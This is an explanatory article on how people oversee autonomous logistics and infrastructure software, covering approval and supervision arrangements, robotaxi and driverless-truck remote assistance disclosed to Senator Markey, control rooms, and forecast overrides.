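# Human oversight of autonomous logistics and infrastructure systems

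## What does it mean for a person to oversee an autonomous system?

Human oversight of autonomous logistics and infrastructure systems is the work people do to watch, approve and correct software that moves goods, drives vehicles or runs power grids and railways. Such software now makes many decisions that dispatchers, drivers and control-room engineers used to make. The companies and public bodies that run it usually keep a person in the process to catch its mistakes, and the law sometimes requires them to. Engineers and psychologists have studied this role since at least the 1970s, first with undersea vehicles and aircraft and more recently with artificial intelligence (AI).

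Suppose an accident closes the motorway ahead of a distributor's refrigerated trailer, which is carrying chilled food for supermarkets. The planning software proposes sending the load to a different warehouse, an hour to the north, that has a free dock. A dispatcher sees the proposal on her screen, with a new arrival time and a cost, and clicks "approve". What did her click add to the software's proposal?

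If the proposal was sound, the dispatcher's review only delays the food by a few minutes. But suppose the northern warehouse's cold store broke down that morning and nobody has entered this in the software. A dispatcher who has heard about the breakdown, or who calls the warehouse to check, will reject the plan and save the load. If she instead approves every plan that appears, the load will be lost, and her approval will look the same in the log as any other.

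### Which systems, and how fast they decide

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) uses "autonomous" for systems that perform tasks with little or no help from people. In logistics, that covers software that decides how much stock to order, which truck carries it and which route the truck takes, as well as software that drives the truck. In infrastructure, it covers software that decides which lines on a grid carry current, which train goes first at a junction or when a pump needs repair. A program that only proposes a switching action and waits for an engineer to accept it is a borderline case, but it belongs here because the engineer's acceptance is a form of oversight.

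The speed of a decision limits what a person can do about it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) sorts infrastructure decisions partly on this basis. Load balancing on a smart grid can happen within milliseconds, too fast for people to intervene, so its safety has to come from constraints and fallbacks that engineers build in beforehand. Routine operation and predictive maintenance (forecasting when a part will fail) leave time for someone to watch and take over. When service is being restored after an outage, the paper calls for a person to approve each high-impact action in advance, since an error could do major physical harm. In a crisis, it calls for people to set the goals and limits within which the software works. These categories are based on law, technical standards and earlier literature, not on a trial, and the paper presents them as ideal types that one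 operator may well use side by side.

Many logistics decisions don't have to be made immediately. A replenishment order can often wait for hours and a reroute for some minutes, but a driverless truck that meets a fallen tree has seconds to react.

### A working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when somebody uses an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. The definition grew out of a meeting of researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German seminar centre, in the summer of 2025.

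"Deliberate" carries a good deal of weight here. It means that an organisation has assigned the job and trained someone for it. A warehouse worker who notices an odd delivery and rings the office has done the distributor a favour, but nobody gave her the task, and nobody can count on her doing it next time. (*Reviewer* is a convenient word for anyone who does have the assignment, since job titles vary a great deal.)

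The definition by Gaube and colleagues measures the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. Some people would prefer a broader definition. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of the Dagstuhl meeting, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues include a legal scholar's list of aims that also contains human agency and accountability. For example, a food distributor may want a dispatcher's name on every reroute so that someone can answer to the customer. That may be reason enough to employ her, but putting her name on a reroute does not protect the food, so it would not make her oversight more effective under Gaube and colleagues' definition.

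They distinguish three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last:

- **Handover.** A person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
- **Error detection.** A person recognises that the system has got something wrong and decides whether to *override* it, that is, to reject or change what it proposed or did.
- **Synergy.** A person overrides the wrong decisions and leaves the right ones alone, up to the point where person and system together do better than either would separately.

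Synergy is the hardest because people make mistakes too. A dispatcher who rejects a good reroute has added a risk of her own.

Gaube and colleagues also argue that oversight needs at least three layers. *Real-time oversight* means dealing with single outputs before they do damage, as when the dispatcher stops the trailer from going north. *Systemic oversight* means reviewing many decisions together and changing the system, the task or the organisation around it. For example, an analyst might find that the software has been sending deliveries late to the same small shops for three months, and change the planning rule. No single decision would reveal that pattern. *Compliance oversight* means enforcing legal and contractual duties. For example, a food-safety officer could read the trailers' temperature records and insist on a change to the software.

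The layers describe roles, so one person can hold several. The layers also depend on each other. A dispatcher who keeps rejecting reroutes to the same warehouse can save each load, but she probably cannot fix the data that produces the reroutes, so she has to pass the problem to someone who can.

### Four arrangements

Within these layers, an organisation can place its reviewer at different points relative to the decision. The arrangements are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the reviewer does nothing.

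| Arrangement | Reviewer's role | The chilled load, if nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Approving before the act | Validator | The reroute does not happen |
| Supervising during the act | Supervisor | The trailer turns north |
| Answering when the system asks | Remote assistant, in the case of vehicles | The software applies its fallback, such as holding the trailer at the next rest area |
| Auditing afterwards | Auditor | The trailer has already gone north, and later loads may follow |

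A *validator* must approve a decision before it takes effect. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare this person to a gate because the process produces no effective decision without approval, even if that approval is routine. This protects against an absent reviewer, since the system cannot reroute a truck until someone approves it. But delaying a decision is safe only when the status quo is safe. If a motorway closes, for example, chilled food in a stopped truck gets warmer while the new route awaits approval.

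A *supervisor* watches a system that acts by itself and can stop or override it. Baum and Laux call this person a switch. Many such systems give the supervisor a short time to veto an action, and carry it out if there is no veto. People did this kind of work long before modern AI. *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), a chapter from the US National Research Council, described a growing number of jobs that gave operators very high levels of responsibility "and very little to do".

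Baum and Laux argue that a supervisor contributes something even on a day when she never intervenes. Her watching makes no causal difference to the decisions she lets pass, they say, but she would have stopped a bad one. Their argument works only if she really would have stopped it.

In the third arrangement, the system runs alone and requests help when it meets something it cannot handle. The Dagstuhl report sketches a fleet of driverless vehicles in which one *remote assistant* is responsible for a whole area without watching any vehicle continuously. The vehicles refer critical situations to the assistant but make time-critical decisions themselves. The assistant can choose a route, call in other help or put the vehicle into a safe state, but does so between other tasks and with limited information. If no person answers, the vehicle needs a *safe fallback*, an action it can take by itself,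 such as pulling off the road. The weakness of this arrangement is that errors the system fails to recognise never reach the assistant. For example, software that has no record of the broken cold store will not send a request about it.

An *auditor* examines decisions after they have taken effect, so her corrections can change only the system's future behaviour. Baum and Laux point out that a reviewer who checks a whole batch of decisions before release can still stop each one, even if the batch is a day old. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of a system under periodic review, uses Baum and Laux's terms for this arrangement and expects oversight of less critical tasks to become more common. Replenishment orders seem a natural case, since a surplus pallet of tinned tomatoes does little damage in the week before someone notices it.

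People can also set limits before the system makes any decisions. They can forbid certain routes, cap the size of an order or set the temperature at which a trailer must go to the nearest cold store. Baum and Laux count this as a kind of oversight, as long as people keep inspecting the results and revising the limits. Calvert reports a similar idea from the debate on autonomous weapons, "boxed autonomy", in which a person confines the system to an operational box. For decisions that take milliseconds, this may be the only control available. However, no one reviews the individual decisions, so cases that people did not foresee when they set the limits go unchecked.

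One machine can combine several of these levels of oversight. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs a person's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the person overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. Calling that car "supervised" is therefore not very informative unless one specifies which decision is meant.

### Older scales, and the two loops

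*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) described these differences as a scale of ten levels of automation, from the person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without regard to the person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added that a system can have different levels of automation for four kinds of function: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The distributor's software might collect traffic reports and predict delays by itself, propose a warehouse, and leave the dispatcher to send the instruction.

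That refinement shows where a reviewer depends on the system. Even a dispatcher with the final say over the warehouse may know nothing about the load except what the software shows her.

Baum and Laux object that the scale hides its most important step, which is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. This reverses the effect of a reviewer's silence, so a dispatcher who is away from their desk blocks every reroute at level 5 and lets every one through at level 6.

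The same distinction separates the two most common phrases in current discussion, *in the loop* and *on the loop*. Baum and Laux describe a validator as in the loop and a supervisor as on the loop. They also place an auditor on the loop, with a delay. Other writers use the terms more loosely. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "human in the loop" for systems that make most routine decisions alone and bring people in for exceptions, which is closer to the remote assistant's job. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the confusion to the term's different origins. In aviation, the human in the loop prevents unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human's responses help to train the model. A company that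 says its freight software has a human in the loop may mean any of these.

Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a person in the loop is the default at present, and many expected a move to on the loop. One interviewee, who strongly favoured in-the-loop control for the energy industry, thought that growing confidence in a system would let operators "incrementally release the human". A year of approvals would support that confidence only if the people approving would have noticed an unreliable system.

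### Nominal and substantive review

Human review protects against an autonomous system's errors only if it would change the outcome when the system is wrong. Review that would not is *nominal*. Review is *substantive* when it finds a useful share of the system's errors in time and the reviewer can correct them.

Several papers draw a similar distinction. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in software built on language models, contrasts ceremonial sign-off with a review that actively questions the evidence and reasoning. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement, and recommends that organisations test their reviewers' power instead of merely claiming to have a human in the loop. *LAAF*'s distinction concerns how the reviewer works. The question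 about outcomes is a stricter test, because a dispatcher can study every proposal carefully and still miss the broken cold store if she sees only the software's incorrect temperature data.

Logs cannot show whether human review is substantive or nominal while the system is making correct decisions, because both kinds of review leave identical records. Review can also be substantive for some kinds of error and nominal for others. A reviewer who reliably spots a wrong delivery address may never spot a faulty sensor. Any test of oversight also has to count the harm done by mistaken overrides, since someone who rejected every reroute would stop all the bad ones but block the good ones too. The conditions that make review substantive in practice, including time, information and authority, are a larger subject than the definition.

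In an example with invented figures, the distributor's software makes 1,000 replenishment and rerouting decisions a week. Ten of them are wrong, meaning that someone who knew all the facts would have decided otherwise. One reviewer has 1,000 minutes a week to check the decisions. In a real case, neither she nor her manager would know how many decisions were wrong, or which ones. On the screen, a decision to send a trailer to a warehouse with a broken cold store looks much like the other 999.

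## Which oversight jobs do people hold today?

The dispatcher with the chilled load can reject any reroute that appears on her screen. A remote assistant for a driverless truck has less power, because the truck's software can reject her suggestions. Both jobs count as human oversight. Such jobs differ in who starts the interaction, what the person sees, how long she has to respond, and whether she can refuse or stop what the system is doing.

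### Driverless trucks

Aurora Innovation has hauled freight in Texas with driverless trucks since spring 2025. It employs remote assistance specialists in Pittsburgh and in Coppell, Texas. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to Aurora and six other companies to ask who assists their vehicles remotely and how often.

In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, the company's reply to the senator, Interiano (2026) explains that the truck starts every interaction. Its software sends a trigger when it meets a situation that would benefit from human judgement, such as an unusual road closure. The specialist answers with information or advice. She cannot steer, brake or accelerate, and the software follows her suggestion "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely". Interiano compares this to the help dispatchers give human drivers. The comparison fits the advice, but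 a dispatcher can also call a driver who hasn't called in, and Interiano describes no way for a specialist to contact a truck that hasn't sent a trigger. He also doesn't describe what she sees on her screen.

Markey had asked for the average and worst-case delay before a person responds. Interiano gave neither figure, but answered that the delay should not affect safety because the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no specialist responds for any reason. If this fallback works as he describes, the truck can stop safely without a specialist and needs one only to continue. A late response would then delay the delivery, and perhaps spoil some chilled food, but would not cause a collision. The fallback does not cover problems that the software fails to notice.

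The specialists cover the fleet day and night in 12-hour shifts, working three or four days and then taking three or four off. Aurora tells them to leave their workstations during breaks, restricts personal devices and idle conversation in the room, and lets them report fatigue without penalty. How tiring a shift is must depend partly on the number of triggers, which Aurora has not disclosed. When asked how often trucks request help and how often the help changes the truck's plan, Interiano wrote only that the frequency "varies". The risks of a shift with two triggers, spent mostly waiting, would be quite different from those of a hurried shift with two hundred.

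The senator also asked about any crash or near-miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Interiano replied that specialists only give advice, without saying whether any such event had occurred. Motional, a robotaxi company that received the same questions, wrote that it had had none.

### The observer in the cab

For a while, Aurora's trucks also carried a human observer, whose job is harder to define. Less than three weeks after the driverless launch, Aurora put the observer in the driver's seat, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025). The observer had already been riding in the back on some trips. PACCAR, which makes the trucks, had asked for the change. In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), wrote that PACCAR was concerned about "certain prototype parts" in its vehicle platform,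 but that Aurora did not think the observer was necessary for safety.

Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the observer in Aurora's trucks would "be able to intervene if needed". But Urmson wrote that the observer "will not operate the vehicle" and that the software would remain responsible for all the driving, including pulling over. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) recounts that Aurora told a trade magazine the observer's role was limited to monitoring the trip and helping with a breakdown. A spokesperson said that observers could sit in any seat because they did not interact with the truck while it drove itself.

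Aurora's own account is the better guide to the observer's job, because Aurora assigned it. By that account, the observer had no assigned power to intervene, so the job doesn't meet the definition of oversight by Gaube and colleagues, which requires both monitoring and intervention. It remains unclear whether a person in the driver's seat could have braked in an emergency. A motorist who saw someone behind the wheel of an Aurora truck would probably have assumed more protection than the company said was there.

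In July 2026 Aurora launched a second generation of trucks with nobody in the front seats. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* reports that the rest of Aurora's driverless fleet had carried a passive observer since the fleet's launch, and cites a Morgan Stanley note that PACCAR and Volvo had not yet fully approved operation without one. So the truck maker, as well as the software developer, can determine whether a person rides along. A roadside assistance worker may still sit in the back of the new trucks on longer routes, but an Aurora spokeswoman quoted in Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* said these employees are not observers.

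### Robotaxis and shuttles

May Mobility, which runs driverless passenger vehicles from its base in Ann Arbor, Michigan, gives its assistants a somewhat different task. According to the company's reply to Markey, they suggest driving choices, or approve choices the vehicle proposes, when a choice might take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. If a van is blocking the lane, for example, and the vehicle proposes an unusual way round it, the assistant can judge that proposal instead of devising a route herself.

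This gives her some of the power of a validator, because a choice outside the approved range needs a person's agreement. The driving software must also validate the manoeuvre, and can reject, adjust or delay it if road conditions have changed. Aurora's specialist also needs the software's validation, but Interiano does not describe trucks that propose a plan for the specialist to approve.

Assistants at May Mobility work a shorter day than those at Aurora. They do just under seven hours of active work, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes and half an hour for lunch. Managers watch some sessions live and turn poorly handled ones into training simulations. Neither company has published error rates for its assistants, so outsiders can't tell whether the shorter day leads to better advice.

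Motional's assistants do much the same work, but the company's reply describes more clearly what they see on screen. The vehicle stops safely and sends the assistant a description of its situation and a proposed plan. She can see the surroundings through the vehicle's exterior cameras and sensors, but she can't see the cabin. She may approve the plan or suggest another, such as two successive lane changes to get round a congested pick-up area. At an emergency scene she may also direct the vehicle to move or stop safely, though the software still carries out the manoeuvre. Aurora and May Mobility do not mention this power.

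The questions that reach Motional's assistants have changed. The share of interactions about unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by early 2026, because the vehicles had become better at changing lanes and avoiding things. Motional gave no totals, so it is unclear whether people now help less often. The shift does suggest that experience from a few years ago may not prepare an assistant well for the questions she gets now.

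Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has given the most detail about the size of its operation. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its assistants wait in a pool rather than watching any vehicle continuously, and software assigns each request to someone with the right certification. Requests range from simple checks, such as whether a car is clean or occupied, to finding a path around an obstacle. Waymo's reply to Markey gives the average response time as "a matter of seconds", during which the car keeps driving or waiting autonomously. The car can also reject the advice. At a Senate hearing, Waymo's chief safety officer compared the arrangement to "phone a friend", according to Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026).

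On 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. Some of the fleet will have been parked or charging, so each assistant served fewer moving cars than that, and Waymo told Markey that its operator-to-vehicle ratio was confidential. The number of rides is a better guide to the assistants' workload. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week. That leaves less than two minutes of assistant time per ride, even if nobody ever sat idle. This limit is consistent with a few short requests per ride, or with one request in every ten rides, but not with a person remotely driving each car.

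The February figures are already old. Waymo plans to expand its fleet five-fold to 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). At the February ratio, it would then need about 470 assistants on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because, it says, requests per mile have fallen materially as the software has improved. This may well be right for ordinary days, but the average request rate is less useful for predicting how many assistants Waymo would need when many cars require help at once, as they did during a blackout in San Francisco.

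Waymo reserves the hardest cases, such as collisions and dealings with the police, for an Event Response Team based entirely in the United States. These agents have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get out of a lane on a fast road. Waymo had never used the tool outside training when it wrote to Senator Markey.

Tesla gives its remote staff more direct control than Waymo does. They can change a vehicle's path, nudge it forwards or backwards over a short distance, or restart its systems. As a last resort, they may take direct control from a standstill and at up to 10 mph, according to Tesla's reply. Either the vehicle or a passenger can start an interaction. Staff cannot choose when to connect to a car, because Tesla's software assigns them to requests, so they are no freer than Waymo's staff to notice a problem that neither the car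 nor a passenger has reported.

Zoox, another robotaxi company, shows its assistants what the vehicle's sensors detect and what actions it has planned, and tracks how busy the assistants are. If too many are occupied, the company can bring in more people, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to customers. The last measure is unusual among the replies because it adjusts the amount of driving to the number of assistants available.

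### Markey's findings and the companies' position

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report based on the companies' replies and follow-up correspondence, has five main findings:

- All seven companies refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles.
- Only Waymo uses assistants overseas. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines.
- Only Waymo has a substantial share of assistants without a US driving licence.
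- The delay in sending information between vehicle and assistant, known as *latency*, varies considerably from company to company.
- Every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but a federal investigation casts doubt on this.

The companies generally argue that assistance is not driving, because the software handles steering, braking and collision avoidance at all times and people only supply context that it lacks. Tesla is the exception, because it lets people take control as a last resort. The industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium made the same distinction in a 2023 best-practice document, which Aurora helped to produce. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's programme against that document at Waymo's request and confirmed that its policies and practices conformed. This is decent evidence that Waymo's assistants do not drive the cars,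 though an audit of practices does not measure how often the assistants are right.

Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo replies, reasonably, that the raw number of requests is not informative because its cars resolve the "vast majority" of them before anyone answers. Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the driving plan, which would avoid this problem, but Waymo treated both figures as trade secrets. May Mobility objected that companies count sessions differently, so a comparison could mislead. A common definition would address that objection better than withholding the figures.

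The finding about latency is weaker than it looks. One-way delays ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has established a dangerous level for remote assistance. Waymo's median delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad, but the whole exchange takes seconds, so most of the wait comes from assigning the request, looking at the scene and entering an answer. Safety depends on how much the road can change in those seconds and whether the vehicle detects the change.

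The overseas assistants' competence is also disputed. They hold Philippine licences, and Waymo says it trains them in local American road rules, retrains them every six months and keeps the most complex tasks away from them. Markey's office answers that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing an American test. Neither side compares the mistakes of overseas and US-based assistants. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Colorado Politics that people had not thought through the security implications of remote staff watching live footage of Washington.

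The fifth finding bears on the companies' central claim, that their software will reject unsafe advice. After an assistant gave it incorrect information, a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, according to the federal investigation that Markey's office cites. There is good reason to believe the claim when the sensors can see a cyclist in the suggested path. But a vehicle requests help partly because it cannot resolve something by itself, so if the answer is wrong, the software may have little to check it against.

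When a car loses contact and pulls over, this shows that it may need a person to continue its journey, but not that it needs one to avoid harm, which is the senator's safety concern. Markey's office therefore goes too far when it also reads this fallback as an admission that vehicles depend on people. The replies contain no data on how often, if ever, cars need a person to avoid harm.

### Control rooms for power, rail and air traffic

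People in infrastructure control rooms usually have more authority than remote assistants and much less automation to supervise. AI4REALNET, a project funded by the European Union and Switzerland, studies how AI might help these operators. Its partners include the grid operators TenneT and RTE and the Swiss Federal Railways. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) surveys current practice and proposes a design in which the human operator and an AI assistant make decisions together.

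When a power line nears its limit, a grid engineer looks for an action that will relieve it. She uses live and forecast data and tests possible actions in simulations, relying heavily on experience. Software rarely proposes an action. One exception is GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator (a company that runs a high-voltage grid).

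GridOptions gives the engineer a range of options, with evidence for and against each, rather than a single recommendation to accept or reject. This is meant to draw on her expertise and discourage both blind acceptance and blanket distrust. She makes the choice and can refuse every option, but the line remains overloaded until somebody acts.

The paper summarises an earlier proposal by Marot and colleagues, in which an AI agent for the grid would raise an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its own actions. This would give the engineer time to understand the situation before she has to deal with it. The alarm resembles a truck's request for help, except that the engineer is already in the room watching the grid.

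Railway dispatchers step in when a delay or a blocked track upsets the timetable. The Swiss railways' Rail Control System shows them the traffic in real time and offers possible routes, and the German railways have an automatic dispatching assistant. Much of the newer research, in which many AI agents learn to reroute trains together, takes place in simulators such as Flatland. So dispatchers today are more likely to choose a route with a computer's help than to supervise an AI system that runs the line.

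Air traffic controllers are ultimately responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart. They instruct pilots without waiting for software to prompt them. Airspace capacity depends mainly on how much of the airspace controllers can monitor on a given day. Air traffic is growing by about 2% a year, so the industry has a reason to want automated help.

Time pressure varies widely within air traffic management. Planners who balance flights against available controllers can start up to seven days ahead, so they have ample time to review an automated recommendation. A controller with two aircraft on converging paths has much less time. The same AI technique could therefore be easy to oversee in one part of the service and very hard in another.

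In the framework that AI4REALNET proposes, the assistant would explain its proposals, let operators explore alternatives, and prompt them to reflect and contribute. It could also show operators patterns in their own decisions so that they might notice their biases. A regulatory officer would check decisions against agreed standards. The paper does not test whether operators who work this way catch more errors.

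### Offshore platforms, ships, drones and warehouse robots

Other sectors combine these arrangements in different proportions. An operator in an onshore control room may run an offshore oil or gas platform with few or no people aboard. She watches pressures, temperatures and alarms, and can start or stop equipment at any time. Automatic shutdown systems act without her input on the fastest dangers, such as a sudden gas leak. She mostly handles slower problems, where she has minutes or longer to work out what a pattern of alarms means.

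In a remote operation centre for ships, the operator follows a vessel through radar, cameras and position data. Software keeps the vessel on a planned route and alerts her to an encounter it cannot resolve, but she can usually intervene without an alert. Ships move more slowly than trucks, which gives her more time, but they need a long distance to stop. An order to halt may therefore come too late even if she notices the danger minutes before the collision.

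A drone delivery supervisor typically watches several aircraft on a map while software flies each along its route. If the weather worsens or a helicopter approaches, she can order an aircraft to hold, return or land. An aircraft that loses contact with her needs its own fallback, and it cannot simply stop where it is, as a robotaxi often can.

The oversight job with the lowest stakes is in the warehouse. When a robot arm cannot recognise or grip a parcel, it sends a picture to a person, who marks the parcel or a place to grip it. The person must answer within seconds for the arm to keep pace with the conveyor, but a slow answer usually just leaves the robot idle or sends the parcel to a manual station. The person can also refuse a request by setting the item aside.

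### Orders and cloud systems

Planners and engineers have begun to review the work of *AI agents*, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. For example, an agent might detect that a warehouse is running short of tinned tomatoes, choose a supplier and draft an order. The planner sees the quantity, price and delivery date, and perhaps the forecast used to set them, and often has hours to approve, change or reject the order.

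A company may approve small orders automatically and send only the large ones to an employee for review. She is then a validator for the large orders and, at most, an auditor for the rest. The size threshold determines which errors she can stop. An agent that orders slightly too much of everything could cost the company more over a year than one absurd order, and she would see none of those orders before they went through.

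The engineer who approves changes to a cloud system (rented computers and storage that run other organisations' software) has a similar job. An agent proposes a change, and she sees a list of what it would create, alter or delete, often with test results. Nothing happens until she approves. If a service has already failed, the time she spends reading prolongs the outage. She can often undo a bad change, but she can restore a deleted database only if somebody kept a good copy.

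### The jobs compared

The entries for vehicle companies are based on the companies' own statements. The entries for offshore platforms, ships, drones, warehouses, purchasing and cloud systems describe typical arrangements, which vary by operator.

| Job | Who starts the interaction | What the person sees | Time available | Power to refuse or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora remote specialist | Truck | A trigger from the truck; Aurora does not describe the display | Not disclosed; truck pulls over if nobody answers | Advice only; software can reject it |
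| Aurora in-cab observer | Nobody, while the truck drives itself | The trip from inside the cab | Whole trip | None assigned, on Aurora's account |
| May Mobility assistant | Vehicle | A proposed driving choice | Not disclosed | Can withhold approval; software can also refuse |
| Motional assistant | Vehicle | Exterior view and a proposed plan | Vehicle usually waits, stopped or very slow | Can approve or suggest a plan, and sometimes direct a stop |
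| Waymo assistant | Vehicle | Information for a specific request | Seconds on average | Advice only; software can reject it |
| Tesla remote operator | Vehicle or passenger | Not described in detail | Not disclosed | Can change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph |
| Grid engineer | Engineer, or an alarm | Live data, forecasts, simulations and sometimes AI options | Often short | Chooses the action |
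| Railway dispatcher | Dispatcher, after a disruption | Live traffic and possible routes | Often short | Chooses the route |
| Air traffic controller | Controller | Traffic in her airspace | Short on the day; up to seven days for planners | Instructs pilots and bears final responsibility |
| Offshore operator | Operator, or an alarm | Process readings and alarms | Minutes or longer; automatic shutdown acts faster | Can shut equipment down |
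| Ship operator | Operator or vessel | Radar, cameras and position | Usually minutes | Can intervene, but the ship stops slowly |
| Drone supervisor | Supervisor or aircraft | Several aircraft on a map | Seconds to minutes | Can order a hold, return or landing |
| Warehouse exception handler | Robot | A picture of the item | Seconds, at little risk | Can set the item aside |
| Purchasing planner | AI agent | A draft order | Often hours | Can reject or change orders sent to her |
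| Cloud engineer | AI agent | A list of proposed changes | Minutes to hours; less in an outage | Can reject a change and often undo it |

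## What do people know that the systems do not?

A reviewer can improve on a system's decision when she has information the system lacks, or cares about something it doesn't take into account. Operators tend to call all of this "context". The word covers at least five different things, and *contextual judgement* is judgement that uses any of them.

| What the reviewer has | In logistics | In infrastructure |
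|---|---|---|
| A fact that nobody entered | A shop has phoned to say that its freezer is full | A rail yard has flooded but still appears as open on the screen |
| News of a change since the model was built | A product is new and has no sales history | A new solar farm has changed the flow of power on a line |
| Concern for people outside the system's objective | The cheapest route takes trucks past a school at nine in the morning | Robotaxis that stop at a junction in a blackout hold up everyone else |
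| The aim behind a rule | Trucks must unload before the shop opens, to protect customers, but today the shop is closed | A train must wait for a late connection, but the connecting train is empty |
| Authority to accept a trade-off | A manager may pay one customer's late fee so that a hospital gets its order first | A grid operator may choose which district loses power |

### Which gaps can better software close?

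Software has become much better at detecting change. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,320 stock-ordering problems based on real and synthetic sales data. The models, all fast and fairly cheap ones such as Gemini 3 Flash, also received text such as product descriptions and calendar dates. They detected sudden shifts in demand and used general knowledge, for example that swimwear sells in summer. They could also infer that an order had gone missing when the loss was unreported.

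A standard inventory formula had none of these abilities, but it handled the arithmetic of long delivery times better than the models, which sometimes mistook noise for a shift in demand. The best results came from a model that was given the formula's recommendation and could override it. With Gemini 3 Flash, this combination scored 0.538 on a scale based on profit, compared with 0.445 for the formula alone and 0.494 for the model alone. As of 2026, then, some software can use common sense about a product and recognise that conditions have changed.

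If the planning software has no data on the breakdown at the cold store in the north, however, a more sophisticated model will send the chilled load there just as a simple one would. Someone has to connect the warehouse's temperature sensors, enter the breakdown by hand or allow the software to query the warehouse. After that, the dispatcher no longer has an advantage over the software.

A model may have the information that parents don't want trucks outside a school, but a planner that minimises cost won't take their wishes into account until someone changes its objective. A human reviewer may not consider them either, since she works for the company too. After the San Francisco blackout, Smith argued in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin were "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles. He described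 local officials as often among the best informed people in the field and the least empowered.

However good its model is, a system still lacks the authority to make some decisions. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe decisions in power, rail and air traffic that affect several parties, involve conflicting objectives and must be made quickly. Software can estimate the cost of cutting power to either of two districts, but that doesn't give it the right to choose between them. An organisation can grant some of that authority in advance. For instance, a distributor might let its software pay late fees of up to £500 without approval and require a manager to approve larger ones.

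A language model can often guess the aim behind a rule, such as why trucks must unload before a shop opens. But it may ignore the rule on a day when the shop is closed only if someone has permitted that.

### Planners who change forecasts

People who override software often say that it lacks context. Amazon warehouse managers complained that a staffing program overreacted to brief slowdowns in package volume, according to the newsletter item *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (Shopifreaks). Amazon planned to enforce the program's decisions more strictly. The managers may well have been right, but to know whether their overrides helped, we would have to compare the results with what would have happened without them.

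Planners' demand forecasts are fairly easy to compare with the software's, because the software's number stays on file after a planner changes it and later sales show which was closer. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) made this comparison in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* for more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. On average, planners changed 75% of the software's forecasts.

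At the three companies other than the retailer, the changes reduced the mean absolute percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. This error is the average gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference and sometimes made the forecasts less accurate. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners only dare to make large changes when they have good information about a coming event.

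Downward changes were much more useful than upward ones. More than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction, which Fildes and Goodwin attribute mainly to optimism. They calculate that if the three companies had allowed only downward changes, the error would have fallen by over 20 points. They don't recommend banning upward changes, since planners sometimes have good reason to expect higher sales, but the figure suggests that bad adjustments were cancelling out a lot of useful knowledge.

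At the retailer, upward changes raised the error from 32% to 65%. However, the planners were often estimating a level of stock that demand would rarely exceed, rather than the most likely sales. Some of their numbers may have been sensible for that purpose, but they had never clearly defined that level or worked out how often they were willing to run out, so neither they nor the researchers could tell. An override can look like an error simply because the reviewer who made it and the person assessing it have different aims.

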